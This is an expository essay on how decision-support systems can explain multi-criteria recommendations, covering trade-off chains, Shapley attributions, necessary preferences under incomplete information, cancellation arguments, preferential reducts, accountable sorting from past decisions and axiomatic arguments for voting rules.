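How often the method can explain a comparison depends on which trade-offs the designer allows. Ouerdane reports that with both one-to-many and many-to-one trade-offs, it can explain over 90% of comparisons on synthetic data, and that the share seems to approach 100% as the number of criteria grows. This makes sense, since more criteria can be grouped in more ways. In an earlier result for six criteria, more than three quarters of comparisons had an explanation whatever the weights. These are good figures for such a restricted language, although the remaining comparisons need another kind of explanation.

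One solution is to compare both options with a third. Amoussou and colleagues suggest justifying a choice with a tree of comparisons that links the recommended option to all the others, directly or indirectly. Their example also includes an option with c, d and e. The recommended option beats this third option because b outweighs d and e (126 to 111) and f and g outweigh c (78 to 77). The third option beats the one with c, e and g because d outweighs g. By transitivity, the recommended option beats that one too, and every step is of an allowed type. This works because the third option introduces d, which neither of the original options has. However, the explanation is longer, mentions a criterion irrelevant to the original question, and includes a step with a margin of only one point.

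### A medical example

The same method applies to any model that compares cases by adding up weighted inputs. Ouerdane describes a logistic regression that predicts from nine features of a tissue sample whether a breast tumour is malignant. A logistic regression calculates a weighted sum and converts it into a probability, so the sample with the higher sum always has the higher predicted probability. More than 99% of the comparisons between samples had a covering explanation.

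In one comparison, sample x522 scores higher than sample x495 despite being lower on five features. The explanation has three steps:

- Five more points for bare nuclei outweigh six fewer for uniformity of cell size, three fewer for marginal adhesion and one fewer for single epithelial cell size.
- Five more points for clump thickness outweigh seven fewer for uniformity of cell shape.
- One more point for bland chromatin outweighs one fewer for normal nucleoli.

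All three steps are correct under the weights. But Ouerdane concludes on the slide that x522 is more likely to be *benign*, which appears to be a mistake. The model predicts malignancy and all its weights are positive, so the sample with the higher score is more likely to be malignant. The mistake illustrates a limit of this kind of proof, because the three trade-offs establish only that one total is higher than the other and would look just as convincing with the wrong label.

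The trade-offs here also depend on medical facts rather than the user's priorities. A member of an admissions committee can reject the claim that biology outweighs diagnosis and epidemiology because it doesn't match the committee's priorities. A doctor would need medical evidence to dispute the claim that thick clumps of cells are a stronger sign of cancer than irregular cell shapes, and might have no opinion about how seven points on one scale compare with five on another.

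### Explanations that name only the pros

Most rival methods produce a shorter explanation by selecting the criteria that matter most. In *A general framework for explaining the results of a multi-attribute preference model*, Labreuche (2011) objected that earlier research did not formally justify which arguments it selected, and set out to provide a justification for models based on weights.

In the same year, Labreuche, Maudet and Ouerdane studied a related question for a weighted majority model, in which one option beats another if the criteria in its favour have the greater total weight. They called an explanation complete if its statements guarantee the recommendation, as a sufficient reason does. They proved that the complete explanation that is easiest to read never contains a statement against the recommended option, because such a statement can't help to guarantee the recommendation.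 Their formal definition of the best explanation therefore excludes a kind that a person might want. In an example written by hand, Ouerdane concedes that a rival is better on the most important criterion, then argues that the other criteria together matter more.

A weighted majority model also ignores the size of each difference. It would rank y above x, because the subjects in which y is better have a total weight of 19, against 18 for x. Candidate x wins under the additive model only because x's lead in biology is so large, and an explanation that just lists which candidate is better in each subject would leave this out.

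Erwig and Kumar (2022), in *Explaining Results of Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, do take the size of each pro and con into account. They call the cons the "barrier" and any set of pros that outweighs it a "dominator". Their explanation is a *minimal dominating set*, a dominator with as few members as possible. In their example, a BMW scores 0.95 and a Honda 0.89. Compared with the Honda, the BMW loses 0.01 on price and 0.03 on fuel efficiency, but gains 0.07 on safety and 0.03 on comfort. Safety alone exceeds the barrier of 0.04, so it is the whole explanation.

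This is very close to Klein's procedure from 1987, which selects the largest pros until they outweigh the cons. In the first section's example of s1 and s2, both methods select c and e. Erwig and Kumar's formal definition is slightly looser than their description in words, because it accepts any dominator from which nothing can be removed. Under that definition, e, f and g would also explain s1, since they weigh 130 against 128 and all three are necessary.

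For the two cars, the covering explanation "safety outweighs price and fuel efficiency" would be almost as short, and the few extra words would show the buyer what they are giving up. The methods differ more for the two candidates. The minimal dominating set is biology, forensic pathology and genetics, because without any one of them the pros no longer exceed 184. The method therefore selects every pro and doesn't shorten that side of the explanation. The decision maker must accept that three subjects together outweigh three others, with no smaller claims to check.

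Erwig and Kumar's approach has an advantage when criteria come in levels, as they do in the analytic hierarchy process, a widely used method of scoring options. It records the contributions at every level, so a system can explain a recommendation at any of them. In a second version of the car example, with different numbers, the buyer's own opinion counts for 60% and expert advice for 40%, and the Honda beats the BMW by 0.516 to 0.484. At the level of individual criteria, the Honda's advantages in price and fuel efficiency (0.076 and 0.068) together outweigh the BMW's advantage in safety (0.112). At the level above, the buyer's opinion favours the Honda by 0.048 and the experts favour the BMW by 0.016. Both explanations are correct, but a buyer who saw only the first wouldn't know that the recommendation went against the experts. Erwig and Kumar later extended the approach to problems with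 very many possible solutions in *Explanations for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2024).

### Giving every criterion a score

Many feature attribution methods are based on the *Shapley value*, which comes from the theory of how to divide the gains from cooperation. To compare y with x, we could change y's grades to x's one at a time and record how much each change adds to the total. The Shapley value of a subject is the average amount that changing its grade adds, over all possible orders of making the changes.

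In an additive model the order makes no difference. Changing the biology grade always adds 126 points, so its Shapley value is 126, and the value for chemistry is −70. The Shapley values are therefore the same as the last column of the table of grades. They include every con and show the size of each difference, which a covering explanation does not. But they are in arbitrary units, and the decision maker still has the original problem of working out how three positive numbers make up for three negative ones.

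Attribution is more informative when criteria interact, as the commute and the restaurant did in the earlier hotel example. Suppose a shorter commute adds 30 points to a hotel without a restaurant but only 10 to a hotel with one, and a restaurant adds 40 points when the commute is long but only 20 when it is short. A hotel with both advantages then scores 50 points more than one with neither. The Shapley values are 20 for the commute and 30 for the restaurant, although a shorter commute doesn't add 20 points to either kind of hotel.

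Labreuche and Fossier (2018), in *Explaining Multi-Criteria Decision Aiding Models with an Extended Shapley Value*, adapted the idea to models that arrange their criteria in a tree. They listed the properties that a measure of influence ought to have and proved that exactly one measure has them all. Anyone who accepts those properties should therefore divide the credit this way, but the proof doesn't show that a reader can use the result. The measure is also hard to calculate, since even ten criteria have more than 3.6 million possible orders. *Explanation with the Winter value* gives faster exact methods for calculating a related measure for Choquet integrals, a class of models that can give weight to combinations of criteria as well as to single ones.

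Covering explanations have no direct equivalent for models in which criteria interact. If the value of a short commute depends on whether there is a restaurant, the commute may outweigh the price for one hotel but not for another. The steps then can't be judged separately with everything else equal, so a chain of them no longer proves that one option is better. A designer who expects strong interactions has to choose between attribution scores, which hide the interactions, and trade-offs stated with the conditions under which they hold, which would make each step longer.

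## How can a system explain a recommendation when it knows only some of the user's preferences?

Most people can't say what their weights are. A traveller who has to divide 100 points between price, comfort and commute will probably make the numbers up. Saying which of two hotels they prefer is much easier, so many systems ask for a few such comparisons and infer the rest. But a few comparisons usually fit many different sets of weights, which may rank the other hotels differently.

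If a system picked one set of weights that fits and treated it as the traveller's own, the choice would be rather arbitrary, as Kadziński, Corrente and colleagues (2014) point out in *Preferential reducts and constructs in robust multiple criteria ranking and sorting*, and any explanation would depend on numbers the traveller never gave. Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński present their more cautious method in *Robust multiple criteria ranking using a set of additive value functions*. It keeps every additive value model that fits the comparisons. Necessary preferences hold in all of these models, and a *possible preference* holds in at least one.

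### Conclusions that hold whatever the weights

Formally, x is necessarily preferred to y if U(x) ≥ U(y) for every additive value model U that meets two conditions:

- An improvement on a criterion never lowers its value uᵢ.
- U(a) ≥ U(b) whenever the decision maker has said that a is at least as good as b.

"Preferred" includes ties here, so it really means "at least as good as".

Ouerdane's 2026 talk illustrates this with nine hotels and six features that a hotel either has or lacks. These are the seven hotels that matter for the example:

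| Hotel | Low tourist tax | Breakfast | Near the city | Wifi | Pool | Sports hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| D | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| E | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| F | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| G | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| H | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| I | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

The traveller has made four comparisons, each of which depends only on the features that differ between the two hotels.

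| | The traveller's comparison | What it implies about the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | G is at least as good as F | wifi ≥ low tax |
| 2 | E is at least as good as F | breakfast + wifi ≥ pool + sports hall |
| 3 | H is at least as good as I | low tax + pool ≥ location + sports hall |
| 4 | G is at least as good as H | location + sports hall ≥ low tax + breakfast |

The traveller has not compared hotels G and D. G has wifi and a pool, D has a low tax and breakfast, and they are otherwise the same. To find out whether G is necessarily preferred, the system can assume that D scores higher and look for weights that fit both this assumption and all four comparisons. If there are none, G is necessarily preferred. This search is a linear programming problem, which computers solve quickly. Kadziński, Badura and Figueira (2019) apply the test to a hiring decision in *Using a Segmenting Description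 approach in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding*.

The system first has to check that the comparisons are consistent. If they aren't, no set of weights fits them all, so every conclusion passes the test, including both G over D and D over G.

The traveller's comparisons are consistent, and no weights that fit them put D ahead. But telling the traveller that a search for such weights failed is a poor explanation, because the traveller can't repeat the search.

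### Adding up what the user said

A theorem about linear inequalities, Farkas's lemma, provides something easier to check. Let d(x, y) be a list with one entry for each feature: +1 if it is a pro for x, −1 if it is a con and 0 if it is neutral. Then x is necessarily preferred to y exactly when

d(x, y) = λ₁d(a₁, b₁) + … + λₖd(aₖ, bₖ) + μ₁e₁ + … + μₙeₙ

for some numbers λ and μ that are all zero or more. Each pair (aⱼ, bⱼ) is one of the user's comparisons. Each eᵢ is a list with +1 for feature i and 0 elsewhere, and it represents dominance, the assumption that having a desirable feature is never worse than lacking it. In other words, a conclusion is necessary exactly when the system can reach it by adding up the user's own comparisons, repeating some if necessary, and then adding any dominance it needs. (If a criterion has more than two levels, the list has an entry for each step between neighbouring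 levels.)

Such a sum proves the conclusion. Every term on the right is worth at least zero in every model that fits, so the left side must be too. Conversely, Farkas's lemma shows that if no such sum exists, some set of weights agrees with every comparison and still puts y ahead.

To justify recommending G over D, the system adds comparisons 1, 3 and 4. The left sides contain wifi, low tax, pool, location and sports hall. The right sides contain low tax twice, location, sports hall and breakfast. Cancelling the items that appear on both sides leaves wifi and pool on the left and one low tax and breakfast on the right, which is the comparison between G and D. If D had no sports hall, G's advantage would be larger, and a dominance term would account for the difference.

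This result matters because necessary preference is defined in terms of infinitely many models, and showing someone any one of them would not be useful. *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* acknowledges that the relation could therefore look like a black box. The sum contains no weights, only what the traveller said and the assumption that having a pool is no worse than not having one.

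### Chains of preference swaps

Few travellers would want to check a sum of three inequalities, so in the same paper Belahcene, Labreuche and three colleagues look instead for a chain of alternatives, real or imaginary, that leads from the recommended option to its rival. Each alternative must be necessarily preferred to the next, and each link must be either a preference swap or a case of dominance.

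Getting from G to D takes two swaps. Exchanging G's pool for breakfast gives hotel I, and then exchanging I's wifi for a low tax gives D. The explanation in Ouerdane's talk is that, everything else being equal, the traveller prefers a pool to breakfast and wifi to a low tax. The traveller stated the preference for wifi directly in comparison 1. The preference for a pool follows from comparisons 3 and 4, because G is at least as good as H, H is at least as good as I, and G and I differ only in that G has a pool and I has breakfast. A system could show this reasoning to anyone who doubts the first swap.

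The swaps can again come in either order. Belahcene and colleagues suggest starting with the strongest argument or with what the user said, but they leave the choice to future research with users.

If each criterion has two levels, a chain exists exactly when the system can pair every con with a different pro that necessarily outweighs it. This makes the search fairly simple. The system tests each pro against each con with a small linear program and then looks for a pairing that includes all the cons.

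For G over A, the search fails. Hotel G is near the city and has wifi, while A has a low tax and breakfast. We already have everything we need to prove that G is at least as good, since comparisons 2 and 3 together with two copies of comparison 4 add up to exactly this conclusion. But there are only two ways to pair the features, and in both of them location has to outweigh something, either breakfast or a low tax. Suppose the weights are as follows:

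| Feature | Low tax | Breakfast | Location | Wifi | Pool | Sports hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

All four comparisons hold, although comparisons 2, 3 and 4 are ties. Location doesn't outweigh anything. (Adding 1 to every weight would give the same result for a traveller who cares at least a little about location.) So neither pairing is necessary, and no chain of swaps of any length leads from G to A. As with known weights, the method is logically sound but not logically complete.

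A second example in the paper makes this gap look worse. A user renting an office prefers a large one with a short commute, no gym and a high rent to a small one with a long commute, a gym and a low rent. If the gym moved from the second office to the first, the first would obviously be even better, and the user has practically said so already. But the system can't explain this with swaps, because the only con is now the high rent, and the user's other comparisons imply that a low rent outweighs each of the pros on its own.

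A designer can avoid the problem by choosing which comparisons to ask the user about. Belahcene and colleagues prove that if the criteria have two levels and the user compares only alternatives that differ on two criteria, then swaps can explain every necessary preference. Only the first of the traveller's comparisons is of this kind. The hotels on offer rarely form such pairs, so most of the questions would have to be about hypothetical hotels.

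### How long can a chain get?

When each criterion has two levels, chains stay short because each swap uses up one pro and one con. A chain for n criteria needs at most ⌊n/2⌋ + 2 alternatives, including the two at its ends. For six criteria, that is at most five alternatives, connected by four links.

With more levels, there is no limit on the length of an explanation, even for three criteria. The proof compares the alternatives (0, 0, 0) and (2p, −p, −p), where p can be any whole number. The chain between them changes the first criterion by one unit at every link, and trades it against the second and third criteria in turn. Neighbouring links therefore involve different pairs of criteria, and the system can't merge them into a larger swap. The shortest chain has a length of at least 2p, so for p = 10 the explanation has a length of at least 20. The researchers built this worst case for the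 proof, and a user would have to state many preferences to produce it. Still, a designer who lets users compare arbitrary prices and commutes can't promise a short explanation.

Real alternatives also have values that the user never mentioned. Belahcene and colleagues round these to values the user has considered, always against the recommendation. Suppose the person renting an office has only considered commutes of 15 and 50 minutes and floor areas of 200 and 400 square metres. If the recommended office has a 45-minute commute and 450 square metres, the system treats it as having a 50-minute commute and 400 square metres. It treats a rival with 180 square metres as having 200. A conclusion that holds after this rounding also holds for the actual values. But if the rival's commute were only 10 minutes, the system couldn't conclude anything, because the person hasn't said how much it is worth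 to cut the commute from 15 minutes to 10.

### Letting the user's own comparisons into the chain

A comparison the user has made should be as easy for them to accept as a swap, however many criteria it involves. In *Des explications transitives questionnables au service de l'élicitation de préférences additives*, Amoussou, Belahcene and colleagues (2023) allow both kinds of step in the same chain.

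This is enough to explain why G beats A. The traveller said that G is at least as good as H. Hotel H is in turn at least as good as A, because they differ only in that H has wifi and A has a sports hall, and comparisons 2, 3 and 4 together imply that wifi outweighs a sports hall. This proof has two steps, and the traveller has already agreed to the first. It seems clearly better than any explanation based on location and breakfast.

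Such chains don't always exist, though. Suppose a traveller who is choosing between packages of five items, p, q, r, s and t, says only that

- p and r together outweigh s,
- p and s together outweigh q and r, and
- r and s together outweigh p and t.

Adding these up and removing what appears on both sides shows that p, r and s together outweigh q and t. But we can't reach this result one step at a time, because each comparison lets us exchange two items for others, one of which is already in the package. For example, we can't exchange p and r for s when we already have s. We can't swap single items either, because none necessarily outweighs another.

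### Cancelling across comparisons

To explain every necessary preference, a system therefore needs a form of argument that can combine comparisons without putting them in a chain. Belahcene, Labreuche and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Options with Argument Schemes Powered by Cancellation*, propose one. The system writes the preferred options on the left and the others on the right, crosses out any value that appears on both sides, and reads the conclusion from what is left. For G over A, it uses comparison 2, comparison 3 and comparison 4 twice:

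| Feature | How many of E, H, G and G have it | How many of F, I, H and H have it | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low tax | 2 | 3 | One on the right |
| Breakfast | 2 | 3 | One on the right |
| Near the city | 3 | 2 | One on the left |
| Wifi | 4 | 3 | One on the left |
| Pool | 3 | 3 | Nothing |
| Sports hall | 2 | 2 | Nothing |

We can think of this as choosing between two four-night trips, comparing a different pair of hotels each night. The trip on the left is at least as good every night, so it is at least as good overall. The trips differ only in the ways that G and A differ.

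The same procedure works when criteria have many levels. In the paper's own example, a traveller makes two comparisons:

- A four-star hotel with no restaurant, a 15-minute commute and a price of $180 is better than a two-star hotel with a restaurant, a 45-minute commute and a price of $50.
- A four-star hotel with no restaurant, a 45-minute commute and a price of $50 is better than a four-star hotel with a restaurant, a 15-minute commute and a price of $100.

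Both commutes, the $50 price and one of the four-star ratings appear on both sides and cancel. So, for equal commutes, a four-star hotel at $180 without a restaurant is better than a two-star hotel at $100 with one. The comparisons prove slightly more than this, because the lack of a restaurant counted against the four-star hotel twice. The simpler conclusion follows from that stronger result by dominance, so the system can leave out the double count.

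Belahcene and colleagues prove that cancellation explains all the necessary preferences under the additive model and nothing else, so the method is logically sound and complete. This follows from Farkas's lemma, since an argument by cancellation is the sum from earlier written as a table. The multipliers in the sum may be fractions, though, and a table can't contain half a comparison. The system then has to multiply everything until the fractions disappear, and the resulting table may prove the conclusion several times over. In one example with six features, no table proves the conclusion just once, but four comparisons add up to exactly two copies of it.

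Another drawback of completeness is that explanations can be long. Finding an explanation is easy, because the linear program that tests a conclusion also gives the multipliers, but finding the shortest one is NP-complete. The proof relies on the vertex cover problem, which is to choose as few points in a network as possible so that every link has a chosen point at one of its ends. The printed proof assumes that each link outweighs the two points at its ends, which corresponds to a different problem that computers can solve quickly. The result still holds, because the argument works if we assume instead that each point outweighs all the links that meet there. However, the result is about worst cases, which are unlikely to arise when a user has made only ten comparisons.

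I worry more about whether people find the tables convincing. Belahcene and colleagues measure difficulty by the number of criteria, comparisons and copies of the conclusion, and say they have no experimental evidence for this measure. Someone who readily accepts that wifi outweighs a sports hall might still distrust an argument that counts one of their statements twice.

The table makes it fairly clear what a user can object to. The paper presents cancellation as an *argument scheme*, a fixed pattern of inference with questions people can use to challenge it. A traveller might withdraw one of the comparisons, or object that a sports hall is worth less when there is already a pool, so the two sports halls on the left don't cancel the two on the right. A system would then need a different preference model, and explaining the old one better wouldn't help.

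### Asking the user to confirm a step

A system can also handle gaps in the swap method by using a swap it can't prove and asking the user about it. Ouerdane's talk gives such an explanation for G over A. Everything else being equal, the traveller *might* prefer being near the city to having breakfast, and does prefer wifi to a low tax. The second swap is comparison 1. The first is only a possible preference, true for some of the weights that fit and false for others. Amoussou and colleagues call an explanation with such a swap a *questionable explanation*. Their *Questionable Stepwise Explanations for a Robust Additive Preference Model* (2024) develops the idea further and adds numerical experiments. According to Ouerdane, allowing such swaps lets a system explain much more when it has little preference information.

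If the traveller agrees that location matters more than breakfast, the chain becomes a proof. If the traveller disagrees, the chain fails, but the recommendation still holds because G beats A for all the weights that fit, including those that put breakfast above location. This could easily confuse a traveller who has just rejected half of the argument for G and expects the system to reconsider. To explain why it hasn't, the system would need the proof through hotel H or the cancellation table, so it might do better to start with one of those.

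The main reason to ask about a questionable swap is that either answer rules out some of the remaining weights. Asking about a necessary swap gives the system no new information, because the swap follows from what the user has already said. Amoussou and colleagues show how this could work with an invented decision maker choosing one of eight alternatives. The decision maker's initial comparisons leave five that could still be the best. The system then explains four necessary preferences in turn, and the decision maker accepts or rejects each swap.

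| Explanation | Swaps accepted | Swaps rejected | Alternatives that could still be best |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Second | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Fourth | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The procedure finds the right alternative, but not very efficiently. After the second explanation, the two remaining alternatives differed on only two criteria, so one direct question would have been enough to choose between them. The third explanation was instead about a different pair of criteria and made no progress. The example also assumes that the decision maker never makes a mistake or changes their mind, which is a strong assumption about someone who is still working out what they want.

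### Which of the user's comparisons force the result?

Chains and tables show how a conclusion follows, but a user may only want to know which of their own comparisons are responsible for it. Kadziński, Corrente and colleagues call a minimal set of comparisons that forces a result a *preferential reduct*. The only reduct for G over D is comparisons 1, 3 and 4, and the only one for G over A is comparisons 2, 3 and 4.

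A system can find a reduct by leaving out one comparison at a time. If the conclusion still holds without it, the comparison stays out, and otherwise it goes back in. Kadziński and colleagues demonstrate this on a ranking of 24 countries by the quality of their democracy, with five criteria and five initial judgements:

1. Japan ranks above South Korea.
2. Fiji ranks above Thailand.
3. The Philippines ranks above Mongolia.
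4. Indonesia ranks above Malaysia.
5. Kyrgyzstan ranks above Kazakhstan.

Papua New Guinea therefore ranks at least as high as Malaysia, and the procedure traces this result to judgements 1, 3 and 5.

Every necessary preference has a reduct, so the method is complete in this sense. (The reduct is empty if the winner is at least as good on every criterion.) But Amoussou and colleagues object that a reduct doesn't show the reasoning, and it is hard to see how Kyrgyzstan is relevant to the ranking of Malaysia. Part of the reasoning, which the reader has to work out from the scores, is that Malaysia's only advantage over Papua New Guinea is its political culture (7.5 against 6.25). The Philippines ranks above Mongolia despite a much lower score on that criterion (3.75 against 5.63), which limits how much weight it can have.

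A result can also have several reducts. For example, judgement 3 alone implies that Myanmar must come between 20th and 24th, and so do judgements 2 and 4 together. A user who sees only the first reduct might withdraw judgement 3 and be surprised that the result still holds. Kadziński and colleagues therefore also report the *core*, the judgements that belong to every reduct. Withdrawing any one of these would undo the result. The core is empty for the Myanmar result because the two reducts above share no judgements.

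Reducts are most useful when they are small, as the hiring example in Kadziński, Badura and Figueira's paper shows. A chief executive has to choose a sales manager from 15 candidates, each scored out of 100 for sales management experience, international experience and human qualities. The chief executive considers candidates 6 and 9 equally good. They have the same score for international experience, but candidate 6 is 26 points ahead on sales management and candidate 9 is 63 points ahead on human qualities. If value rises in proportion to the score, as the example assumes, 63 points of human qualities are worth exactly 26 points of sales management.

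This one judgement implies that candidate 14 is better than candidate 1. Candidate 1 is also ahead by 63 points on human qualities, but candidate 14 is ahead by 58 points on sales management and by 27 on international experience. The reduct contains nothing else, and in this case the reader can follow the reasoning without help.

It also exposes a possible mistake. The chief executive had ranked five candidates and put candidate 14 fourth, below candidate 8. That contradicted the tie between candidates 6 and 9, so the chief executive removes candidate 14 from the ranking to make the judgements consistent. The system then concludes that candidate 14 is necessarily the best of all 15. This follows from the remaining judgements, but someone who had just ranked this candidate fourth out of five should be suspicious of it. The chief executive could have given up the tie instead. It is the first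 judgement to reconsider, because the tie alone puts candidate 14 above candidate 1.

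## What lets a decision maker defend a recommendation to others?

An explanation that satisfies the decision maker may not help them persuade others, because it can rely on preferences that others don't share. For example, the chief executive who appoints candidate 14 may have to justify the choice to a board. The system's explanation relies on the chief executive's judgement that candidates 6 and 9 are equally good, and a board member who disagrees with that judgement has no reason to accept conclusions that depend on it.

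In *A Model for Accountable Ordinal Sorting*, Belahcene, Labreuche and colleagues (2017) judge an explanation mainly by whether it gives the decision maker *accountability*, the ability to own a recommendation and defend it to sceptical third parties. They contrast accountability with three more familiar goals. People *trust* a system that is consistently accurate, but then hand the decision over to it. *Transparency* gives people access to the algorithm, whether or not they can understand it. *Persuasion* may convince the decision maker without equipping them to convince others. An earlier poster by the same five researchers, *Challenges in Explaining Decisions (and some links to Social Choice)*, says that a decision maker should also be able to transfer ownership of the recommendation.

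Accountability is harder than persuasion because the sceptics never stated the preferences that the recommendation depends on. They can also bring up similar cases and ask why they turned out differently. The system usually won't be there to answer them, so the decision maker has to understand the argument well enough to continue it alone. The 2017 paper therefore avoids anything a decision maker might struggle to explain, including weights and scores, and builds its explanations from past decisions. Past decisions make good premises because a sceptic who accepted them at the time can't easily reject them now.

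### Arguing from past decisions

The paper is about sorting, where the system assigns each candidate to a class, such as accepted or rejected, instead of ranking them all. In *non-compensatory sorting*, a candidate either passes or fails each criterion, and is accepted if the criteria they pass form a *sufficient coalition*. Adding a criterion to a sufficient coalition never makes it insufficient. The method is called non-compensatory because an outstanding result on one criterion can't make up for a poor result on another. If the pass mark in biology is 50, a student with 90 gains nothing over a student with 51. Under the additive value model, a large lead in biology could decide the whole comparison.

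The 2017 paper uses a version without pass marks, in which the system compares a new candidate with earlier ones. One candidate *outranks* another if it is at least as good on a sufficient coalition of criteria. The system follows two rules:

- A candidate must outrank every candidate in a lower class.
- A candidate must not outrank any candidate in a higher class.

The decision maker never has to say which coalitions are sufficient, because the system infers this from past ratings. The paper's example has six past ratings and two new candidates, X and Y. Higher numbers are better.

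| Candidate | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 0 | Three stars |
| A2 | 3 | 2 | 2.1 | 1 | Three stars |
| B1 | 2 | 2 | 1.3 | 1 | Two stars |
| B2 | 3 | 1 | 3.7 | 0 | Two stars |
| C1 | 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 | One star |
| C2 | 1 | 1 | 4.1 | 0 | One star |
| X | 2 | 2 | 1.1 | 0 | ? |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1.8 | 0 | ? |

X can't have three stars, because B1 is at least as good on every criterion and has only two. If X had one star, then B2, with two stars, would have to outrank X. B2 is at least as good as X on every criterion except the second. But C1 is also at least as good as B1 on every criterion except the second, and C1 has the lower rating, so this can't be enough for one candidate to outrank another. X must therefore have two stars.

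A decision maker could give this argument in a meeting without notes. Someone who wants to give X one star would have to revisit the decision on B1 or C1, or explain why the same comparison should apply in one case but not the other.

The argument depends on the two rules, however. Suppose that two or more stars count as acceptance and one star as rejection. A committee might accept anyone who scores 3 on criterion 1, and anyone who scores at least 2 on criterion 2 and 1 on criterion 4. This is also non-compensatory sorting, but with pass marks. It gives the right result for all six past cases, and it rejects X. A sceptic could therefore fairly say that the past decisions don't determine whether to accept X.

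Another problem is that no rating of Y is consistent with the rules. Y is at least as good as B1 on the first three criteria, and the precedent of A1 and C1 makes that enough for Y to outrank B1, so Y deserves at least two stars. But A2 doesn't outrank Y, because it is at least as good only on criteria 1, 3 and 4, so Y must have three stars like A2. Y also doesn't outrank B2, because it is at least as good only on criteria 2 and 4, so Y can't have more than two stars. Belahcene and colleagues acknowledge that such cases can occur and suggest bringing back boundaries between classes or finding a way to weigh conflicting arguments. At the least, a system should check that some rating is possible before it offers an argument for one. Otherwise, a decision maker may defend two stars in good faith until somebody points out that the comparison with A2 requires three.

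### How much does a committee have to disclose?

The criteria can also be people, such as the jurors on a committee. In *Accountable Approval Sorting*, Belahcene, Chevaleyre and colleagues (2018) consider a committee that publishes its procedure and decisions but keeps its votes secret. Each juror ranks the candidates and approves everyone above a certain point, and the committee accepts a candidate if a sufficient coalition of jurors approves. According to Ouerdane, publishing the votes could expose jurors to threats, worsen tensions between them, reveal personal information about candidates, or help future applicants game the process.

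An auditor may still want to know whether the committee applied the same rule to everyone. Belahcene, Chevaleyre and colleagues prove that a set of decisions is consistent with approval sorting exactly when, for every accepted candidate and every rejected candidate, at least one juror approves the accepted one but not the rejected one. If every juror who approved Ben also approved Dan, Dan would have at least as much support as Ben, so no consistent rule could accept Ben and reject Dan.

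In a version of their example, five jurors each approve their top three candidates out of six, and a majority decides. The committee accepts Ana, Ben and Cara and rejects Dan, Eve and Finn. To satisfy the auditor, it can reveal the following:

- Juror 1 approves Ana and Ben but not Dan or Eve.
- Juror 2 approves Ben and Cara but not Dan or Finn.
- Juror 4 approves Ana and Cara but not Eve or Finn.

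These statements cover all nine pairs. The auditor learns nothing about jurors 3 and 5 and doesn't learn that the majority decides. In the worst case, though, the committee has to reveal something about every juror.

Passing the test is rather weak evidence, because it shows only that *some* consistent rule fits the decisions. The same decisions could have come from a committee in which juror 3 approves nobody and juror 5 can admit a candidate alone. If the committee had promised majority voting, passing wouldn't show that it had kept its promise. Failing is more informative, because it means no version of approval sorting could have produced the decisions.

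When a single rejected candidate complains, the committee needs a different kind of answer. It has to show that it couldn't have accepted this candidate, given certain past decisions. A later section covers how a candidate can challenge a decision. Suppose the committee accepted Cara and rejected Dan, Eve and Finn, and that Max, who was also rejected, complains. The jurors rank the five as follows.

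| Juror | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | Finn, Eve, Cara, Dan, Max |
| 2 | Eve, Cara, Dan, Finn, Max |
| 3 | Finn, Dan, Max, Eve, Cara |
| 4 | Dan, Cara, Eve, Max, Finn |
| 5 | Cara, Eve, Finn, Max, Dan |

If the committee accepted Max, some juror would have to approve Max but not Dan. Only juror 5 ranks Max above Dan, so juror 5 would have to approve Max, and also Eve, whom juror 5 ranks above Max. Some juror would also have to approve Max but not Finn. Only juror 4 could do that, and juror 4 would then have to approve Eve too. But some juror has to approve Cara and not Eve, and only jurors 4 and 5 rank Cara above Eve. Since both would have to approve Eve, the committee had to reject Max.

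A computer can find such proofs by treating the question as a *satisfiability problem*, the problem of deciding whether yes-or-no unknowns can meet a list of conditions. The main unknowns are whether each juror approves each candidate. The conditions require that a juror who approves a candidate also approves everyone they rank higher, and that some juror separates each accepted candidate from each rejected one. The system adds the condition that Max is accepted. If no solution exists, it looks for a minimal set of conditions that contradict each other, which is the proof. The problem is NP-hard, so the search can be slow in the worst case, like the search for covering explanations.

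The argument about Max has a pattern people can follow, in which there are more pairs to separate than jurors who can separate them. Every argument of this kind is valid, so the method is logically sound. Belahcene and colleagues leave open whether every forced decision has such an argument, so the method may not be logically complete.

The proof reveals that the first three jurors all ranked Max below Dan and Finn, though not whom the jurors actually approved or how many approvals a candidate needs. Max may be upset to read this, and the jurors may not want to publish it. Max also learns a good deal about the other candidates. This wouldn't matter much if the rankings came from exam results that were already public, but a committee with confidential rankings has to disclose some of that information to prove its case.

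Sometimes past decisions allow the committee to either accept or reject a candidate. It could adopt a default, such as accepting anyone the past cases don't rule out. Otherwise it has to use its discretion and disclose more. In the paper's example, it could reject one such candidate by revealing that every juror who approves of the candidate also approved of Eve, and that their support wasn't enough for her to be accepted.

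### Justifying an election from principles

Voters who lose an election are also sceptical third parties, but there may be no past decisions to cite. Suppose three people are choosing what their town should build. Two rank the park first, the library second and the pool last, and the third ranks them in the opposite order. Under the *Borda rule*, an option gets two points for each first place and one for each second place, so the park wins with four points to the library's three and the pool's two. A rule that picks the option with the fewest last places would choose the library. Showing the library's supporters the Borda scores won't persuade them if they don't see why those scores should determine the winner.

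Cailloux and Endriss (2016), in *Arguing about Voting Rules*, propose arguing from *axioms*, general principles that a good voting rule should satisfy. They apply the axioms to small imaginary elections. For an election like the one above, the argument has three steps:

1. If only the first voter took part, the park should win, because it is that voter's favourite.
2. If only the other two took part, all three options should tie, because the two rankings are exact opposites.
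3. If we combine the two groups, the first group should break the tie. So the park should win.

The third step uses the *reinforcement* axiom, which requires that if two separate groups of voters have some winners in common, exactly those options win when the groups vote together. Cailloux and Endriss prove that their proof system is sound and complete, so anything that follows from the chosen axioms can be derived. They also give a procedure that finds a derivation for every result of the Borda rule.

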